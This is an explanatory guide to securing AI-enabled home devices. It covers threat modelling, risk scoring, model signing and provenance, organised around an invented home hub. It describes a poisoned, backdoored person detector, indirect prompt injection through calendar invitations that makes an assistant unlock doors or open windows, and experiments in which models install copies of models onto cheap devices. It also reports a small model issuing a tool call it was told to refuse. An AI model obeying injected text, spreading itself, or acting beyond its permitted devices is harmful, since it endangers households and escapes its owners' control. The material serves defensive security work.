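# Securing the AI in Consumer Smart Devices: Models, Training Data, Dependencies, Prompts and Output Checks

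## What an AI-enabled home device is made of and what ordinary device security covers

An AI-enabled device is a connected consumer product whose behaviour depends on a machine-learning model, which may run on the device or on a company's servers. There are now AI-enabled versions of smart speakers, video doorbells, robot vacuums, talking toys and heating controllers. Securing one requires knowledge of both device security and machine-learning security, which developed separately. Manufacturers and regulators have spent years working out that a safe connected device should have no shared default password, run software that only the maker can change, and receive fixes for flaws found after sale. Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers have found ways to make a model misbehave without breaking any of these protections.

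The running example is an invented home hub that sits on a kitchen shelf. It has a microphone, a speaker and a camera, and it controls the lights, the heating and the front door lock. A small wake-word model on the hub detects the phrase that starts a request. A person detector, also on the hub, marks people in the camera's picture. The manufacturer rents a large language model from an AI company and accesses it over the internet. This model interprets what the household says and requests the matching actions. The hub can also read the family calendar, because customers like to ask what is on today.

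### From microphone to lock

Suppose someone in the kitchen speaks the wake phrase and then says "unlock the front door".

The microphone turns sound into a stream of numbers. The wake-word model repeatedly processes about the last second of that stream and outputs a score for how likely it is that somebody has just spoken the wake phrase. The model is a file of *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The *inference runtime* is the software that loads the weights and runs the model, and it has the same kinds of bugs as other software.

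When the score passes a threshold, the hub records the next few seconds and sends them to the manufacturer's cloud service. The service converts the speech to text and assembles the *context*, which is all the input a language model receives before it answers. This includes the manufacturer's standing instructions, the list of devices in the house, the last few exchanges, the words just spoken and, for some requests, calendar entries or the results of earlier actions. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Markers show where each part came from, and the model is trained to treat the parts differently, but nothing in its mechanism guarantees that it will.

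The model then writes an answer containing speech for the household and a *tool call*, a model's structured request for other software to do something, in this case perhaps `unlock_door("front")`. The tool call is only text until the hub's control software parses it and sends a radio command to the lock, where a motor draws the bolt. Drawing the bolt is *actuation*, a physical effect that a device produces, such as unlocking, heating or moving.

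The data crossed several *trust boundaries* along the way. These are points where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and must be checked. Sound enters from a room where a television or a visitor may be talking. Calendar text enters the context from whoever wrote the entry. The tool call passes from the language model to the control software, and this crossing is the most worrying because a mistake before it has produced only words.

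A small home experiment shows what can happen when nothing checks a model's tool calls. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory that was already in use in the house. The compressed weights took up 768 MB, and the model wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Its context listed three devices it could control, a kitchen light, a hall light and an office heater, and included an instruction to refuse requests for anything else. The model produced a correct tool call when asked for the kitchen light, but when asked for a garage light, which was not on the list, it produced an equally well-formed call to switch that on instead of refusing.

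The tool was not connected to anything, and six prompts on one evening are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate. A bigger model would do better. Saxton thought the 4-billion-parameter version would probably have refused, but it needed about 3.6 GB and the board had only 3 GB free. But the model made the call even though the rule and the list were both in its context. An instruction in the context makes an output more or less likely but cannot rule it out. The hub therefore needs an *output check*, which is ordinary, non-AI code that decides whether an action the model requests may go ahead. For the garage light, comparing the call with a list of three names would have been enough.

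### What the baseline protects

Lists of essential security measures for devices existed well before home devices used language models. Governments and standards bodies publish many versions, some of them legally binding, and nearly all include the same four items.

- **Unique passwords.** Each hub leaves the factory with its own password, or makes the owner set one. An attacker who learns the password of one hub gets one hub.
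- **Signed firmware.** Firmware is the software built into the device. For each release the manufacturer computes a hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and uses a private key to make a digital signature over it: cryptographic proof that the holder of that key approved that exact file. The hub repeats the calculation before it installs or starts the firmware and rejects anything that does not match.
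- **Updates.** The manufacturer keeps issuing repairs for a stated number of years, and the hub installs them with little or no effort from the owner.
- **Vulnerability reporting.** The manufacturer publishes an address for people who find flaws, replies to them and fixes what they found.

Longer versions add encrypted traffic, safe storage of credentials, and the closing of any network or debugging interface that the product does not need.

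Each of these measures either keeps outsiders from taking over the device or limits how long they can control it. They rest on a usually unstated assumption that software the manufacturer approved, receiving messages over channels it secured, will do what it intended. That is nearly true for a plug-in timer, but for a machine-learning model the assumption fails in two places.

### How the hub can pass and still fail

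Suppose the manufacturer's engineers download the person detector's weights from a public repository, find the detector accurate on a few thousand test pictures, and build it into the firmware. Unknown to them, someone upstream has used *data poisoning*, which means planting training examples that make the finished model misbehave. The planted examples were photographs of people in a certain yellow cap, labelled as containing nobody. The detector now has a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It misses a burglar wearing the yellow cap but detects other people normally. The engineers still measured high accuracy because none of their test pictures included the cap.

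This hub meets the baseline in full. Its password is unique, and its firmware signature is valid because the manufacturer did approve that exact file. The update system promptly delivers the poisoned weights to every hub. The reporting address works, but a researcher would have to find the cap by chance before there was anything to report. The manufacturer lacked *provenance*, the documented and checkable record of where a model or dataset came from and what was done to it. A signature on the finished product cannot supply that record afterwards.

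The baseline also doesn't cover the language model, because the model was never in the firmware. The AI company can replace it at any time, and within hours every hub may behave a little differently, even though the firmware's version number and valid signature haven't changed.

An attacker can get past the hub's security using only text, without tampering with the device. For example, someone could send the household a calendar entry whose description tells the assistant to unlock the front door. When the owner asks what is on today, the cloud service adds the entry to the model's context. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from quoted text, so it generates the tool call to unlock the door. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which a model wrongly follows instructions hidden in content it reads on a user's behalf. Researchers have attacked a real assistant this way with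 a calendar invitation. The hub receives the call from the right server, over an encrypted connection and in the right format. The attacker needs no password and alters no files, so signature checks don't detect the attack.

### The SharkNinja flaw

Devices still need baseline security. An attacker who can run commands on the hub doesn't need to trick the model with a yellow cap or a calendar entry. They can replace the model's weights, turn off the output check, or send the lock its radio command directly. All of a manufacturer's model protections depend on keeping that attacker out, and in July 2026 it emerged that a large appliance maker had failed to do so.

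SharkNinja, a Massachusetts company, sells Shark robot vacuums. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 bought one, got past the weak protections on its start-up and debugging functions, and extracted its certificate, the digital identity it presents to the cloud service. The vacuums exchange messages with that service, which runs on Amazon's AWS, over named channels, and each vacuum should be able to use only its own. According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution*, the extracted certificate also gave access to the channels of other customers' vacuums. The vacuums would also accept a cloud message called Exec_Command and run what it contained with few restrictions. Together, these two faults let anyone holding one vacuum's certificate run commands on another over the internet, given its serial number. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets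 one stolen certificate run root commands*, reported that the commands ran as root, with full control of the machine.

An intruder could watch through the camera on models that have one, copy the vacuum's map of the rooms, and read the home's Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum stored unencrypted. The map also shows how often the household uses each area, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026).

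While listening in one AWS region for 24 hours, tokay0 saw about 1.5 million Shark serial numbers and counted 673,816 devices that appeared vulnerable. That count was inferred from traffic. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says that tokay0 did not test those vacuums individually. It also found no public evidence of attacks on customers. The working demonstration involved only machines that tokay0 owned.

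Each vacuum had its own identity, so an assessor checking for unique credentials could have correctly passed it. Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester interviewed in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), attributed the failure to confusing authentication, which establishes which device is calling, with authorisation, which limits what that device may do. SharkNinja's cloud authenticated each vacuum properly but then gave any genuine vacuum access to everyone else's. Shuttleworth also warned that testing the firmware, stored credentials and cloud permissions separately could miss how serious the combination was. With the hub, the same mistake would let the owner of one unit open other people's front doors, however good the models were.

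According to tokay0, the fix needed only a change to the cloud settings and no new firmware. It still took about four months. SharkNinja received the report in March, tokay0 published on 13 July with the flaw still open, and the company fixed it on 20 July. An address for reporting flaws is of little use unless someone acts on the reports.

In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer a new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how the machine communicated. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, this gave him access to thousands of other people's vacuums. Vacuum Wars classes this flaw and SharkNinja's as the same type of cloud authorisation problem.

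### Small models on cheap hardware

A device that can run its owner's model can also run somebody else's. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on whether a model could install itself on cheap household electronics and then spread from one device to the next. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports several separate results, which headlines tended to conflate.

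In one test on unfamiliar hardware, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of the 9 hardware types.

Another study tested capacity by splitting a 26-billion-weight Google model across 15 connected off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a hundred-token reply would take more than four minutes. The study shows that about $825 worth of TV boxes can hold a mid-sized model, but the researchers set up the boxes themselves and didn't test whether a model could get into them.

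Only the third experiment involved spreading. It used eight cloud machines, isolated from the internet, that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights anyone can download, got a model running on all eight in four of five trials. The researchers stated two limits on this result, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so GLM-5.2 did not have to break in, and the researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because the devices were too small for it. The model it installed on them was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, according to 林 (2026), in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*. Three other open models, two of them from the 9-billion and 26-billion parameter classes, had no success in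 the same test.

No model copied itself onto a household device, and the possibility that one will is a forecast. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to do them in sequence. They expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if such models keep improving at their historical rate, though they call the date a rough estimate. They think that small self-spreading models "may be possible soon after".

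Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments contained no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. His first two points are right about what happened on the eight machines. They count for less against the forecast, which depends on a trend in small models. Even if a small model passed the test, it would show only that it can get into an unsecured machine.

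The open port in Anthropic's experiment made this step easy for its models, but many real devices have the same port open. It belongs to the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers, and some careless manufacturers ship Android TV boxes with the tool switched on and no login required. 林 cites the security firm Palo Alto Networks on how the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) with no AI in it, entered home networks through commercial proxy services, reached the open port and installed their software. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kimwolf has infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes.

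Shipping the hub with its debugging port closed is the remedy whether or not the forecast comes true, because it blocks both Kimwolf's method and the one in Anthropic's test. Anything that got in another way would have to spread slowly and transfer large files. The Anthropic researchers expect each copy to take a day or more, and Stanciuc notes that internet providers could spot large files passing between devices that do not normally communicate. Even the small model that produced the garage light request was 768 MB, which would be an unusually large transfer from a thermostat to a television.

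## Listing the parts and ranking the risks

The hub's maker can close a debugging port with almost no effort. Most other protections take months of engineering, so the maker has to choose which to build first. To choose, it needs a list of everything the hub depends on, a note of who controls each item, and a way to rank what could go wrong. Security engineers call this work *threat modelling*.

### The inventory

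Much of what steers the hub is text, data or another company's service, so a list of chips and source files would miss it. The inventory needs six kinds of entry:

- Models: the wake-word model, the person detector, the rented language model, and the cloud model that turns speech into text.
- Datasets: the recordings and photographs that trained the two models on the hub, and the pictures the engineers used to test the detector.
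- Libraries: the inference runtime, the code that decodes sound and pictures, and the code that parses tool calls.
- Prompts and other text: the standing instructions, the household's names for its devices, the recent conversation and the calendar entries.
- Tools: every function the language model can request, including ones that only read, such as the calendar lookup.
- Actuators: the lock, the boiler switch, the lights, and anything the household connects later.

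The maker can keep the software and model entries as a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of a product's components.

The maker records beside each entry who supplied it and who can change it now. These are often different parties. A contributor to a public repository supplied the person detector, but only the maker can change the copy on the hub, by issuing a signed update. The AI company supplied the language model and can also replace it overnight. Anyone who can send the household an invitation can change the calendar text.

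The list should also include the model's abilities that the product doesn't use. The hub sends its language model only text, but if the model also accepts pictures, an attacker may find a way to send it one. ETSI (2025), a European standards body, recommends including such unused functions in the threat model in its guide for AI developers. It also suggests asking a security specialist what harm each tool's connections and permissions could do. Developers should also ask what happens if the model uses the tools in the wrong order. A tool that silences camera alerts and a tool that unlocks the door for a delivery may each look acceptable, but together they let someone in without an alert.

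### Boundaries and attackers

Once the maker has listed the controllers, the trust boundaries are fairly easy to draw. At each boundary, the maker notes which code checks the data and records a finding if none does.

The drawing has to show how data moves between the parts, because separating the software is not enough to stop an attack. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistants switch on a boiler and open a window. Google had divided the assistant into parts, each with a private context, and only a central model could start another part. But the calendar part passed its output to the central model, which could then start the part that controlled the home.

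Five kinds of attacker cover most of what can happen to the hub.

- A remote stranger can send messages or attack the cloud service, and can try thousands of homes at once.
- An acquaintance, such as a colleague or a former partner, is already in the household's contacts. Google Calendar has a setting that automatically adds invitations only from known senders. As Nassi and colleagues point out, that setting doesn't stop people the victim knows.
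- A guest in the home can speak to the hub, hold things up to its camera and perhaps plug something in. Someone shouting through the letterbox can do the speaking part.
- A supplier, or someone who has broken into one, can alter a model, dataset or library before the maker ever receives it.
- A thief with the device has unlimited time to take it apart and read what it stores.

An attacker who wants a secret that all hubs share, or a flaw that affects them all, can buy a hub instead of stealing one. The researcher tokay0 started with a vacuum bought in the ordinary way. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the equivalent attacker for cars separately, as an analyst with a spare unit from the parts market. It leaves supply-chain tampering out of its method because the attacker's opportunities and the available evidence are so different, which is a good reason to keep the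 supplier separate here too.

### Scoring a threat

Nassi and colleagues score threats by how much damage they would do and how easy they would be to carry out. They adapted this method from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for road vehicle cybersecurity.

*Impact* is the worst of four scores, each of which can be negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical.

- Financial: a loss under $100 is minor, under $1,000 moderate, under $10,000 severe, and anything larger critical.
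- Operational: the score rises with the effort of undoing the damage. Switching a light back off is minor, and losing an account altogether is critical.
- Safety: an unwanted boiler is moderate, an open window is severe because a burglar could use it, and a threat to life is critical.
- Privacy: revealing the victim's town or neighbourhood is moderate, leaking appointments is severe, and leaking emails, passwords or live video is critical.

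*Likelihood* is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy). The factors are equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and the interaction needed from the victim. An attack is rated very unlikely if the mean is below 0.6, unlikely from 0.6 to below 1.2, moderately likely from 1.2 to below 1.8, likely from 1.8 to below 2.4, and very likely at 2.4 or above. The name is slightly misleading because the factors measure how practical an attack is and leave out how many people would want to try it.

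A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

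If the household connects a motorised window to the hub, an attacker could send an invitation that makes the hub open it. Nassi and colleagues scored the same attack on Gemini. They rated its financial impact negligible, its operational impact minor and its safety impact severe. They rated its privacy impact critical because someone could photograph the occupants at home, so the overall impact is critical. An assessor who found the privacy reasoning far-fetched would still rate the impact severe and the risk very high, because a burglar could get in through the window.

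They scored the attack's likelihood first without defences and then with five in place: isolating the assistant's parts from one another, checking inputs and outputs with simple rules, comparing the model's behaviour with and without the outside text, asking the user to confirm, and limiting how many tools one request can start.

| Factor | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of AI chips) |
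| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (doctoral-level AI skills) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work inside) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (an everyday question) | 2 (an everyday question) |
| Mean | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, very likely | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17, unlikely |

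A threat with critical impact is a critical risk if it is rated "very likely" but a medium risk if it is rated "unlikely". A busy manufacturer might put off dealing with a medium risk until next year.

The same method can compare attackers. Someone who shouts the wake phrase and "unlock the front door" through the letterbox needs no equipment, skill, inside knowledge, preparation or help from the household, so each of those five factors scores 3. The attacker has to wait until nobody is in, so the window of opportunity scores perhaps 2. The mean of the six scores is 2.83, higher than for the calendar attack. With a severe safety impact, the risk is very high, and a maker worried about prompt injection could easily overlook it.

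### How easily the rating moves

Both results for the window are at the edge of their bands. The undefended attack scores 15 out of 18, the minimum for "very likely", and the defended attack scores 7, the maximum for "unlikely". If a competent graduate could get past the defences, the expertise score would be 2 instead of 1. The mean would then be 1.33, making the attack moderately likely and the risk high.

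That matters more because the defended scores are the researchers' judgement of what an attacker would need. Nassi and colleagues did not build the five defences and attack them. They also gave identical scores to all five classes of attack they studied, although the defences differ. For misuse of a single part's own tools, they rely only on the limit on chaining tools, while for attacks that start another part, such as the window, they count all five defences. One defence is unlikely to leave the attacker with exactly the same work as five.

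Google did test the protections it deployed in response, which partly overlap with the five. It reports that the defences held when it reran the original prompts and many variations. It gives no success rates, so an assessor can't turn the result into a score.

A correct score can go out of date in an afternoon. The defended attack scores low because finding a way past the defenses takes months. Once someone publishes a working prompt, the next attacker needs only a laptop, the victim's address and a few minutes, so the mean returns to 2.5 even though the hub hasn't changed.

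Breier and Hou found the same problem in the automotive standard. One of the standard's example methods adds up points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack. Preparation of up to a month scores 4, and anything longer, up to six months, scores 17. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. In one of their examples, the attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks its software. This attack received all four possible ratings, depending on who was attacking and whether someone had already published the method, even though the chip's protection was the same each time.

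The standard's other two example methods err in the opposite direction by giving a very low rating to any attack that needs physical access, whether the target is an open debugging port or a hardened security chip. A maker using either method would have little reason to consider attacks by someone who steals the device.

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, give an example where new research changed a rating. Earlier stealthy attacks on a car's lane-keeping system assumed that the attacker had confidential design data. Their attack learned what it needed from recorded traffic on the car's internal network, and in simulation it pushed the car 1.25 metres sideways. It scored 13 points fewer than a comparable attack using the design data, enough to move the feasibility from low to high.

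They also found that the usual scoring doesn't account for how easily an attack is detected. Their attack set off alarms at most 2.4% of the time and cruder ones at least 66% of the time, yet four of the cruder attacks received the same maximum risk value. For the hub, an attack that opens a window with a spoken announcement would score the same as one that opens it silently at night.

The method also falls short when it is applied to a product line instead of one user, because its impact scale measures damage to a single household. A poisoned detector or a cloud flaw like SharkNinja's affects every customer, so the maker should write the number of exposed homes next to the rating.

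The scores are still useful because an assessor has to give six reasons that a colleague can dispute, and they rank the calendar attack well above most of a device maker's traditional concerns. But the ranking is more reliable than the labels, and the defended scores are the weakest part. Breier and Hou propose a rule for hardware that would also suit prompts, which is that a protection should not count in the rating until there is evidence that it works. Under that rule, the window remains a critical risk until somebody has attacked the finished defences and failed.

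A risk assessment's totals and ratings also need checking. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of their threats are high risk or worse, but their list has 10 out of 14, or 71%. They describe the safety impact of disinformation as minor, which makes it a medium risk under their matrix, but they list it as low.

### Duties from ETSI, controls from RAND

A manufacturer that follows ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has to list the parts and rank the risks, but can choose how to score those risks. Developers and operators must keep an inventory of assets and the connections between them. They must analyse threats, assess the risk of outside components, and give the AI system only the permissions it needs. They must also repeat the analysis whenever they add or change a setting, so adding an "open window" command would mean analysing the hub again.

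ETSI also requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers cannot fix, and requires operators to tell users. This applies to the hub, because its maker cannot fix the rented language model's tendency to follow instructions in quoted text.

The standard has no scale, thresholds or matrix for ranking risks, so two companies could meet it with opposite rankings. Its examples of attacks to consider in threat modelling are data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data. Indirect prompt injection appears in the introduction but not among those examples, so an assessor who used only the examples could miss the easiest way to reach the hub's lock remotely.

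The research organisation RAND starts from the protections. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, offer a questionnaire that suggests security controls for a particular system. The accompanying table in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists 15 families of controls and marks the phases in which each applies: design, development, deployment and operation. Eleven families, including access control, supply-chain security and input checking, apply in all four. The remaining four are:

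| Control family | Design | Develop | Deploy | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output monitoring and safety checks | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure deployment processes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Decommissioning and lifecycle documentation | Yes | – | – | Yes |

This helps with planning when to do the work but hardly helps with ranking the risks, since nearly everything applies nearly all the time. For the hub, output checks should also start in the design phase. When engineers choose the lock, they decide whether it will accept a command alone or also require a PIN, and they may do this before choosing a language model.

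RAND ranks individual controls within each phase by a weighted sum of the known threats each one addresses. For the algorithms in a new design, RAND puts regular penetration tests of trust boundaries and access controls first. For a model built into a customer's product, it puts input checking first, followed by monitoring, network protection, safe storage of keys and a record of changes. None of those five controls would check a requested action against a list of permitted ones. RAND offers its order only as a starting point, since a general ranking can't account for the difference between a model that writes letters and one that opens doors.

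For the hub, physical consequences should decide the order. The table begins with the easiest ways to open the door.

| Part | Attacker | Worst physical result | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone and voice commands | Guest, or someone at the letterbox | Front door unlocks | Does unlocking need a PIN or a tap on the owner's phone? |
| Calendar text in the context | Acquaintance or remote stranger | Door unlocks or window opens | Does ordinary code block these actions after the model has read outside text? |
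| Hub hardware and stored credentials | Thief, or buyer of another hub | Doors unlock in other homes | Does the cloud limit each credential to its own hub? |
| Inference runtime and other libraries | Remote stranger or supplier | Intruder controls every actuator | Do any installed versions have known flaws? |
| Person detector | Supplier | Burglar enters without an alert | Can the maker trace the weights and training data to their source? |
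| Rented language model | Supplier | Wrong device operates after a model change | Does the maker repeat its safety tests on each new version? |
| Heating tool | Acquaintance or remote stranger | Dangerously cold or overheated home | Does the controller enforce fixed temperature limits? |

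## Checking where a model came from before it enters the product

The best time to check the files of the hub's downloaded person detector is before they go into the signed firmware. A seven-step intake procedure works for models that the maker downloads, buys or adapts.

1. Identify the publisher. Malicious repositories sometimes imitate the names of popular models, so the maker should start from the publisher's own website and follow its link. This establishes who stands behind the model but not whether they are careful.
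2. Pin the exact version. A repository's name leads to whatever the publisher put there most recently, while a revision identifier leads to one fixed set of files. With the identifier written down and a copy stored, the engineers who test the detector and the engineers who ship it use the same files, good or bad.
3. Verify the hashes and the signature. Matching hashes show that the download is identical to what the publisher hashed. But an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash printed beside it. A signature is harder to replace because it takes the publisher's key.
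4. Inspect the file format before loading anything. Some formats can run code as they load. A data-only format prevents that, though its numbers may still contain a backdoor.
5. Read the documentation. It should cover the training data, the intended use and the known failures. All of this is the publisher's own account, and the maker can rarely confirm it.
6. Re-run the evaluations. ETSI requires this for any released model that a company intends to use. Good results show that the detector works on pictures like the test pictures. They would not have revealed the yellow cap.
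7. Record the decision. The record names whoever approved the model and lists the revision, the hashes, the test results and anything missing. It stops no attack, but if a flaw turns up two years later, the maker can tell which products contain the model.

If a model is poorly documented or secured, ETSI requires the company to explain in writing why it chose that model, for example because there was no other supplier. The company must also share this explanation with users and add controls to reduce the risk. A maker that buys its detector has more leverage than one that downloads it, because it can write the hashes and training records into the contract.

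Many developers seem to skip all of this. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories. They then mined 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns of use, and none of the patterns included a check on the model's origin. The method finds only common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful developers, and it can't detect manual checks. Still, a maker that copies its loading code from a public example will probably copy code with no origin check.

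### Signing a model made of several files

Suppose the person detector consists of four files. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| `weights.safetensors` | The learned numbers | `4e1b…` |
| `config.json` | The number and size of the layers | `a07c…` |
| `preprocess.json` | How to scale a picture before the model sees it | `93df…` |
| `labels.json` | Which output number means "person" | `6b52…` |

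If only the weights were signed, someone could still change the other three files without invalidating the signature, and a change to `labels.json` could make the camera ignore people. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, covers all the files with one signature. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), it works with any model format and can include datasets.

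The publisher's signing program hashes every file and writes the names and hashes in a list called a *manifest*. It signs the manifest with a private key, then saves the manifest and signature in a separate file so the model's files don't change. The hub maker's program hashes its downloaded copies and compares the results with the manifest. It then checks the manifest's signature with the matching public key and checks whose key that is.

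An attacker who tampers with the detector could try to get past each of these checks.

- The attacker changes one byte of `labels.json`, so that "person" becomes output 7 instead of output 0. The file's hash is now `e8c4…` and the manifest lists `6b52…`, so verification fails.
- The attacker also puts the new hash into the manifest. Now the files match the manifest, but the publisher's signature doesn't, because the publisher signed a different list.
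- The attacker signs the altered manifest with a key of their own. The hashes and the signature are both valid, and only the signer's identity is wrong. A maker that checks for a valid signature without naming the signer it expects would accept these files.
- Nobody tampers with anything, but the publisher trained the detector on the poisoned photographs. The hashes match, the signature is valid and the signer is the right one. The backdoored detector passes.

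Signing protects a model's files only from the moment the publisher signs them, so signing earlier protects them for longer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends also signing the intermediate copies of a model during training and verifying each one before the next stage starts. Different teams often handle the stages and leave the weights in shared storage between them, where an insider could alter the weights.

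### Keys, certificates and the public log

Checking a signer's identity requires some link between a key and a name. A publisher can provide one by posting its public key on its website, but it must then guard the private key for years. Hugging Face has long let uploaders sign with GPG, an older tool that relies on keys people manage themselves. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reported in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* that uploaders rarely did so, probably because managing keys is laborious and error-prone.

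Sigstore, a free signing service that OMS supports, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. The publisher signs in with an ordinary account, such as a work email account, and the signing program creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore then issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that the public key belongs to that account. The certificate expires within minutes. The program signs the manifest with the private key, then deletes the key. Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a *transparency log*, a public record whose entries cannot be deleted. The log shows when the manifest was signed, so a verifier can confirm years later that the certificate was valid at the time.

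The log also helps the publisher detect misuse of its account. An attacker who takes over the account can sign a malicious model with a valid signature, but this leaves a public entry in the log, which the publisher can find only if it monitors the log. The log accepts any valid signature and does not evaluate the model.

OMS also accepts company certificates and bare keys. With a bare key, the maker learns only that the same key signed this version and the last one, unless the maker got the key in a way it trusts.

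Some large vendors now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM publishes Sigstore signatures for its Granite models, partly to gather feedback, and tells users to check that the signer is a particular IBM address. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, among the sites that have integrated OMS, but it describes only a prototype there. None of these accounts reports what share of downloaders verify the signatures.

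A "signed" badge on a catalogue page may not show that a model is unchanged since training. NVIDIA's illustration of its badge shows Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, but users verify NGC models with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature therefore shows that NVIDIA published the files, and a device maker has to trust that NVIDIA received them intact from Meta. In the Kaggle prototype, the site signs each model in the uploader's name during upload, so checking the signature won't detect a change made earlier. The site also runs the check behind the badge, but a device maker should run the same check itself, which takes one command.

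### What a build attestation adds

The signature on the four files shows who approved them but not how they were made. A *build attestation* provides part of that history. It is a signed statement of what went into a build and what came out, normally issued by the service that ran it. The usual framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record covers the identity of the builder, the instructions and parameters it used, the environment variables, and the hashes of everything the build depended on. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a bill of materials doesn't record how the product was made.

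For the person detector, an attestation could record which training service produced the weights, which version of the training code it ran, the hash of the dataset, and the hash of the weights, `4e1b…`. If an insider swapped the weights after training and signed the new ones with the publisher's real key, the signature check would pass, but no attestation would match the new hash. The attestation also helps if someone later finds the yellow-cap photographs in that dataset, because the maker can search its records for the dataset's hash and learn within minutes that its detector is affected.

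The attestation doesn't show that the dataset was clean. It is also only as trustworthy as the service that produced it, so if the training team can write the attestation by hand, it adds little to the team's own signature.

Public models are unlikely to come with attestations. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that only 7.1% named a training dataset, let alone gave its hash. A maker can ask for an attestation in the contract when it buys a model, and can produce its own when it trains or adapts one.

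### Files that run code when they load

Many PyTorch models use Python's pickle format, which stores a program that a small interpreter inside Python runs to rebuild the model. The program can import and call Python functions, so a pickle file can make the computer run almost any command. The command runs during loading, before the model has processed any images. An engineer who loads a malicious detector just to test it may therefore expose the device maker's passwords and signing keys.

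A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The file contains nothing for a loader to execute, although a bug in the loader could still let a malformed file do damage.

The other files in the model's folder can also be unsafe. Some models come with their own Python code, which the widely used Transformers library will run if the developer turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Nguyen and colleagues found developers turning it on in the same line of code that loaded a flagged model. Language models also come with a chat template, which arranges the conversation before it reaches the model, and researchers have planted backdoors in these templates without changing the weights.

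Confirmed malicious uploads are rare. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one project that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face (roughly 1 in 8,400), and another that found 14 among 12,793 (roughly 1 in 900). The projects used different detectors on different samples, so the difference in rates doesn't show that the problem is growing.

The figure of 16,977 flagged models is a different kind of count. A scanner can flag a file for risky features that nobody has exploited, so a flag is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove sabotage. The flagged model with the most references in code is a tiny test model made by Hugging Face. The list also includes Ultralytics' YOLO11, which has 100 fine-tuned descendants and belongs to a family of object detectors that a camera maker might well choose.

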